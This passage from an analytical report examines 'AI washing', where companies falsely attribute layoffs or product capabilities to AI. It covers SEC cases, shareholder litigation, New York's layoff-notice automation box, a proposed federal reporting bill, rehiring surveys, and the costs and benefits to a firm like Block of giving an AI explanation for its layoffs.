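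### Why false product claims are easier to prosecute

In March 2024, the SEC (2024) settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers that had claimed AI capabilities they didn't have. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC's enforcement director at the time warned listed companies to be careful with claims about their "AI adoption", a phrase broad enough to cover AI explanations for layoffs.

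Later cases also concerned products and technology. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the charges against Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases without human help. Prosecutors say contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders and that the automation rate was "effectively zero". In June, Quinn Emanuel called it the first AI-disclosure case heading for trial rather than settlement. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

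Investigators can count how many of Nate's orders a human placed. To disprove a company's claim that AI caused its layoffs, they would have to establish how many people it would have kept if AI had not improved, and no record contains that number. Layoffs can also have several causes. If a company dismissed 3,000 people and AI had replaced 300 of them, its statement that AI was "a factor" would be accurate but would still mislead investors. The SEC can demand board papers, which might show that the directors discussed only falling sales, or that they believed in AI and were mistaken.

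The closest precedent is probably the SEC's settlement with Presto Automation in January 2025. Presto had said that its AI product eliminated human order-taking, but people abroad were handling the vast majority of orders. The claim was about AI replacing workers, but it described a product Presto sold rather than a reason for layoffs.

The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, as Prentice (2026) reports in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. The agency does not appear to be paying attention to layoffs. Its enforcement actions also continued to decline, to 348 in the year to September, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), although the agency's leaders want staff to do more.

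An SEC advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies report AI's material effects on their internal operations. That could require a company to say more about AI's role in its layoffs, but EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the recommendation is not a rule.

### Shareholder suits in 2026

Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026). Most involved companies that develop AI or build data centres and hardware for it. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) sorts such suits into three usual kinds. Neither report has a category for suits over layoff explanations.

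Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has not faced such a suit, even though it credited AI with helping to shrink its workforce from about 5,000 to 3,000, then admitted in 2025 that it had gone too far and began rehiring for some customer-facing work. Investors sued Klarna that December over its disclosure of the risk of credit losses. The suit that Block has agreed in principle to settle concerns Cash App's compliance and user numbers, not layoffs, according to *Fraud Lawsuit Against Owner of Square and Cash App Clears Major Hurdle* (2026) by Cohen Milstein, the law firm leading the case.

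Investors also need a loss to sue over. In the first half of 2026, the median share-price fall behind a class action was 23%. If an AI explanation adds 1% to a company's share price, the price should fall by about 1% when the truth comes out. That is 60 cents on a $60 share, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. The truth would often come out alongside disappointing results, and the company's experts would blame the results for the fall. So the less an AI explanation raises the share price, the harder it is to sue over a false one. At Block, there was no fall to sue over by November, since anyone who bought at the close on 27 February had made money.

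The risk is higher for a company whose shares collapse for some other reason, because lawyers could add its explanation for the layoffs to a broader complaint. Bloomberg Industry Group's *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026), an article from a law firm that represents investors, says courts dismiss AI-related suits less often than others and that more of them settle. This may not hold for suits about layoffs, which would lack product claims that can be checked.

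### What firms must tell the government

New York requires businesses with 50 or more employees to notify the state before large layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

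A few large employers made up much of the thousands of job cuts that companies were publicly blaming on AI, which may partly explain why none of the 160 companies filing in New York ticked the box for automation. If 1% of filing companies reported automation, there would still be a 20% chance of seeing no ticks among 160 (0.99^160). At 5%, the chance would be far below 1%. So either very few of these companies had replaced workers with software, or some preferred not to tell the state. If a company named AI to investors but left the box empty, its shareholders' lawyers could also use the contradiction against it.

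Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner want a national count of jobs affected by AI, and their bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter. The reports would cover layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI, as well as hiring and retraining, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. Hawley introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists no action after its referral to a committee that day. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

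Even if it passed, companies would still decide for themselves which layoffs were "due to AI". But they would have to give a number, and a false number is easier to challenge than a vague sentence in a press release.

### Rehiring after AI layoffs

Surveys suggest that many companies regret replacing staff with AI, though the firms behind them have something to sell. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) collects the main figures:

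| Source and its business | Basis | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Half, recruitment | Survey of 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% of companies had rehired for the same roles they had eliminated |
| Gartner, business advice | Survey of 321 customer-service leaders, October 2025 | 20% had reduced headcount because of AI |
| Gartner | Forecast, February 2026 | Half of companies that cut customer-service jobs because of AI will refill them under new names by 2027 |
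| Forrester, business research | Forecast, late 2025 | Employers will quietly reverse about half of AI-attributed layoffs |

Only Robert Half's figure measures rehiring that has already happened, and Robert Half earns money when companies hire. About 38% of its respondents said they had underestimated how much human quality control they would need. Gartner's 20% amounts to only about 64 companies, which is a small group to base a forecast for all the others on. Forrester expected much of the rehiring to go to cheaper workers abroad, so companies might still save money.

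Rehiring can be expensive. Block expects the February cuts to save about $850 million a year, or roughly $200,000 per job cut. If it had to refill a tenth of those jobs permanently, it would lose about $64 million of those savings a year after tax. Discounted at 10% a year, those losses total $640 million, or 2% of Block's market value before the announcement.

Block would bear the cost of rehiring if it had cut jobs it still needed, whatever reason it had given for the layoffs. A company that dismisses surplus staff and falsely blames AI doesn't need to rehire anyone. The prospect of rehiring may make executives more careful about how many people they dismiss, but it gives them little reason to be honest about why.

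### Staff, customers and sceptical investors

Employees have the most direct reason to resent an AI explanation, because it implies that their own jobs may be next. Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) warns communications chiefs that AI washing undermines trust, and says that less than 1% of layoffs in 2025 were directly tied to productivity gains from AI. Employees who know that a tool can't do their former colleagues' work will recognise a false explanation long before investors do. Nobody seems to have measured how many people leave because of a false explanation. Andy Challenger told *Human Resources Director* that short staff surveys are the best way to check how adopting AI affects morale in general.

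There is less evidence that customers punish companies for AI layoffs. Klarna lost some customers' trust, but that was because its service had got worse. Politicians have mostly responded with reporting requirements, which apply to employers whether or not they publicly credit AI for their layoffs.

Investors who doubt an AI explanation can react immediately, without proof. Such doubts may explain the 2% average fall in share prices that Goldman's analysts found. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) came out three days after the announcement, though Block's shares had already risen by then. If investors don't believe a false AI explanation, the company gains nothing from it but is no worse off than if it had admitted to weak sales, so a struggling company may still think it worth trying.

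For a company of Block's size, a 1% stock gain from naming AI as the reason for layoffs would be worth about $330 million. The table shows how likely each cost would have to be to cancel that gain.

| Possible cost | Amount | Chance needed to cancel a $330 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An SEC penalty like that of the truck maker Nikola, which misled investors about its technology | $125 million | Not enough even if certain |
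| A settlement like the one Block has agreed with investors | $442.5 million | 75% |
| Refilling a tenth of the jobs | $640 million | 52% |

No case over a layoff explanation is known so far, so the chance of a penalty or settlement over one must be far below these levels. Executives may worry more about the risk to themselves than to the firm, since the SEC can seek to bar them from running listed companies. The former head of Kubient, an advertising-technology firm that exaggerated its AI product, went to prison in a related accounting-fraud case.

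Refilling jobs is the most expensive consequence, but a firm pays for that whatever reason it gave for the layoffs. Among the risks that do depend on the explanation, a backlash from staff and the public probably has the most effect at present, because it is the only one that seems to change what companies say. But fear of a backlash discourages true AI explanations as much as false ones.

### Reasons to play down AI's role

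Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that citing AI as a cause on a layoff notice carries "real reputational risk", as quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). A company that wants to impress investors can do so on an earnings call and gains nothing by ticking a box on a state form that journalists and unions may read.

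Employment law gives companies another reason to keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it had used AI systems to help choose whom to lay off and that the systems disadvantaged people on medical or parental leave. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). Using AI to select people for dismissal is different from using it to do their work, but a company facing such a claim has little wish to publicize any role AI played in its layoffs. Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell workers when AI influences decisions about their jobs.

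Saying too little about AI can also lead to a lawsuit. In June, investors sued ZoomInfo, which sells business data, alleging that it had described its AI projects accurately but hidden how much AI was disrupting its older business. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related Securities Litigation Continues to Evolve* (2026) suggests that this could be the next phase of AI litigation. But the ZoomInfo suit is about lost sales, whereas a company that replaces staff with software without disclosing it is hiding a saving. Shareholders rarely sue when profits are higher than they expected.
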